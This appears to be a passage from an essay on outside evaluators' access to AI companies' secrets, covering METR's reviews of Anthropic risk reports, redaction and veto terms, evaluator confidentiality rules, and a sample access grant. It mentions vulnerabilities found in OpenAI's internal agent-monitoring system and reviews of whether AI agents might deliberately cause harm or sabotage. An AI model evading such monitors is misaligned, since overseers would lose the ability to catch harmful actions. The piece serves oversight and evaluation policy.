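On November 27, 2026, the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the withheld information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

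Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He conceded that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne was in effect asking Anthropic to read the committee in. American legislators have had this kind of access to military secrets since Stimson's briefings in 1944, and a statute now sets out what the Pentagon must tell them about special access programs. In the letter, Byrne appeals to the committee's responsibility to scrutinize AI but cites no such law, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

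It's fair to ask what the committee would do with the document. Its members would struggle to interpret ambiguous training data that had divided METR's own team, at least without expert help. But they could judge whether the redactions looked as commercially sensitive as the company said, and politicians are arguably better placed than METR to weigh that against the public interest. The added risk of a leak would depend mostly on how many people read the copy. (At the leak rate invented for the earlier illustration, 20 extra readers would add one leak every 50 years, though politicians may well be leakier than physicists.)

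### Mistakes that outside readers caught

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a company can gain from giving outsiders access. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of its own staff about their use of the model.

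In May, METR pointed out that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. For example, suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could do a colleague's job, and nine say no while one skips the question. "None of the ten said yes" is literally true, but a reader will take it to mean that all ten said no. The skipped answer could have been a yes, which would be a tenth of those asked.

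METR also had larger objections. It said that the survey had too few participants and answer options, and that Anthropic's framing could have affected the answers. It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Hearing both judgments is useful to a company, because people don't notice a bad argument when its conclusion is right, and managers may reuse the argument for a stronger model when the conclusion no longer holds.

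The miscounted answer came from having too few reviewers. Finding it required only comparing the summary with the individual answers, not combining facts from two compartments.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows a gap in these early terms. Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR checked Anthropic's reasoning and saw some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

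METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

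The public sentence was accurate if the estimate was right, and a reader of the public version had no reason to question it. Only someone with both documents could see how much uncertainty the public version left out. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

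Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. When outsiders get access project by project, that access can easily expire before anyone fixes the problems they found.

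### How much to see and how much to say

METR's exercises in 2026 offered different combinations of access and freedom to publish.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say in which non-public evidence it could use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

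The formal terms were stricter for a short review that METR published on October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

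| Exercise | What METR could examine | What the companies could do | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models with visible reasoning, non-public evidence | Approve the use of non-public evidence | Nothing else important, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, August to October | Internal data, staff interviews | Refuse requests, redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

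The exercise that formally gave outsiders the least freedom had nothing redacted, while the one that gave them the closest access to research had the most redacted. This makes sense, since a company has more to hide when outsiders have seen how it trains its models. A reader who judges an evaluation by its number of redactions could therefore prefer the less thorough one.

A company's power to veto a review worries readers more than its power to redact one, even if it never uses the veto. Readers can allow for a blacked-out paragraph, but not for a review they don't know exists. If evaluators write seven favorable reviews and three critical ones, and companies veto two of the critical ones, the public sees eight reviews, 88 percent of them favorable, when the true share is 70 percent.

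Anthropic shared its draft both with and without redactions for METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator who has both versions can tell readers whether the redactions removed anything important.

### The evaluator becomes a hub

An evaluator that works for several competing companies learns secrets they would not show each other. METR is a hub for the whole industry, like the hub in the earlier illustration, and it has responded by creating its own compartments.

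METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, according to an account of its confidentiality rules published in February (METR, 2026). When a company gives it access to an unreleased model, staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in the conversation know which model they mean. Only the researchers evaluating that model can send it questions or read its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code.

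The rules cover leaks that are easy to overlook. Meeting titles can appear on the screens outside conference rooms, and denying that METR has access to one model can reveal that it has access to another. New staff practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

Precautions such as siloing and codenames limit the harm that any one employee or burglar could do, but they also make it harder for staff to combine what they know. METR's exercise involved four companies, so there were six pairs of companies whose findings might bear on each other. If a weakness in one company's monitoring would help explain a strange result at another, someone at METR has to know about both, and siloing reduces the number of people who do. A codename may also keep a colleague from realizing that they have information about the model.

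Attackers have already targeted METR, which disclosed two incidents in an August security update (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole an API key, a password that lets software use a model, and ran up a substantial bill on publicly available models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

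An AI company that admits an evaluator has to think about the evaluator's computers as well as its people. The company can keep the most sensitive material on its own machines and have the evaluator work there, as the US Census Bureau does with economists. Anthropic seems to have taken a step in that direction by providing METR with equipment and office space.

### Trusted access for researchers

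Most outside researchers want an AI model to help with their own work, not to audit the company that made it, and the model's safeguards sometimes get in their way. A scientist developing a vaccine, for example, may need to ask about a dangerous virus, but the public version refuses to answer.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes a Life Science Research Special Access Program that offers vetted customers in fields such as biodefense a less restricted version of the model. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who defend computer systems verify their identity and use the company's models with fewer interruptions. Organizations can request access for a whole team.

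These schemes resemble a clearance more than a compartment, despite the name of the first program. The company decides that a person or organization is trustworthy and has a legitimate line of work, and it doesn't ask again before each experiment. This makes the schemes practical for many people, but a vetted biologist who changes purpose keeps the same access until the company notices.

The schemes also provide almost no information about how the company built the model. Someone investigating why a model misbehaves probably needs that information, though a biologist who only wants help with a vaccine doesn't. For that kind of investigation, the company also has to decide which documents to share and which conversations to allow.

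### A sample grant

Suppose four outside researchers want to study a company's monitor, an AI system that checks another model's chain of thought. They suspect it catches less in the company's new, unreleased model than in the previous one, and they want to know why. The hypothetical access terms below would give them a reasonable chance of finding out.

| Choice | Terms | Historical cost at risk |
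|---|---|---|
| Models | Questions to the old model, the new one and five saved copies from the training in between, with visible reasoning; no copying of weights | Knowing a fact without its reason, like Chernobyl's operators |
| Documents | Descriptions of the training stages, past monitoring results and a list of related documents by title | Not knowing what to ask for, as with Abelson's columns |
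| People | Four researchers, two approved substitutes and a company engineer | Months of waiting, as in Lockheed's "icebox" |
| Duration | Twelve weeks, ending a month before the release decision, plus four weeks later to test any repair | A warning that comes too late, like Christle's on the A-12 |
| Logging | A record of every question, held by security staff who don't work on the model | Losing control of notes, as the A-12 cost team did |
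| Contact with other teams | Direct conversations with the people who trained the model and built the monitor | Facts lost through a go-between, as before the Iran rescue |
| Widening of scope | An answer within three working days, with written reasons for any refusal | Blocking an unplanned discovery, as the Army nearly did with Segrè |
| Publication | Redactions only in agreed categories, no veto, and an expiry date | Lost follow-on work, as with the wartime patents |

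The five copies of the model saved during training are the most valuable part of the grant. The researchers may be able to show from the finished model alone that monitoring has become less reliable, but the earlier copies let them find the stage of training where the decline began, which makes the document describing that stage useful.

The list of titles partly solves the problem the physicist had with the engine report. Some titles may be sensitive, so a company might have to reword a few. But a researcher who sees even a vague title can ask about the project, which isn't possible if the program is unacknowledged.

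An access grant that doesn't allow for substitutes can delay a project. When Robert Christy was sick, Feynman could take his place at Oak Ridge only because Feynman already had access to the work. If access had been strictly limited to four named people, the project might have waited weeks for a replacement's background check.

Managers would probably argue most about how to widen the scope. The researchers can't list in advance every document they will need, because they don't yet know what is wrong with the monitor. If the team makes six requests in twelve weeks and each one stops its work for three days, it loses 18 of its 60 working days, or 30 percent. If each one stops work for ten days, the team loses all 60. In practice the researchers would work on something else while they waited, but their most promising lead would be on hold.

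The rule for unanswered requests also matters. The Pentagon's 210-day deadline for new special access programs works against needless secrecy. Under the grant, three days of silence could similarly count as approval, at least for documents no more sensitive than those the team already has. For anything more sensitive, silence would have to count as refusal, and the request should go to someone senior enough to be embarrassed by the delay.

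Employees who talk directly with the visitors need protection too, as the dispute over Korbak's dismissal suggests. A grant of access should therefore list, before the first meeting, which employees may speak to the visitors and which subjects they may cover. Employees who stayed within the list would know they were safe and would tell the visitors more.

The company needs logs to notice a visitor who is copying answers in bulk or asking about matters far outside the study. But a complete record of the questions also shows which weaknesses the researchers are looking for. If the team that built the model can read it during the study, they could prepare explanations or quietly repair the model before anyone has measured the fault. Security staff should therefore hold the record and open it to others only when they suspect misuse.

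The company and the researchers would agree beforehand on what is too sensitive to publish, such as training recipes and the wording of monitoring prompts. The researchers could always publish their conclusion and say which findings rested on missing evidence, as METR did. Redactions would lapse after a year unless the company renewed them with a written reason. AI methods age quickly, so a detail that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge by then. Without an expiry date, nobody at the company has much reason to go back and release it.

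For each project, the company's staff have to prepare documents, answer requests and attend meetings, and the employees best able to do this work are also the busiest. A company that gave access to 20 such projects would need staff who did little else.

### What a company can take back

The historical comparison is weakest for the models themselves. An AI company can close a researcher's account at any moment and keep a record of every question the researcher asked. Groves could restrict whom people met, but he had no transcript of what they told each other, and no security officer could make Fuchs forget what he knew about gaseous diffusion.

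Companies can therefore let outsiders use a model fairly freely and be cautious mainly about sharing documents or discussing how they made it. The grant above follows this principle, giving access to seven models and a much shorter list of papers.

Withdrawing access stops further use but doesn't undo what the researcher has already learned. Someone who has watched an unreleased model solve a hard problem knows that the problem is solvable, and may have a good idea of how. Saved answers can also help a competitor train a model by distillation.

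Logs are useful only if somebody reviews them. A researcher running automated tests of a monitor might easily send a model 100,000 questions. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to review them all. In practice, software has to pick out the suspicious questions, and a careful thief will try to make theirs look like ordinary tests.

A company's power to withdraw access can also discourage evaluators from criticizing it. Szilard and Franck could complain about compartmentalization in 1945 without losing what they knew about the bomb project. An evaluator that criticizes an AI company, however, may be denied access to the next model, and its knowledge of the old one soon goes out of date. METR's remark about its future access suggests that evaluators are well aware of this risk. A company could reduce the pressure by granting access to several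 models in advance and giving up the right to end it early except for a security breach.
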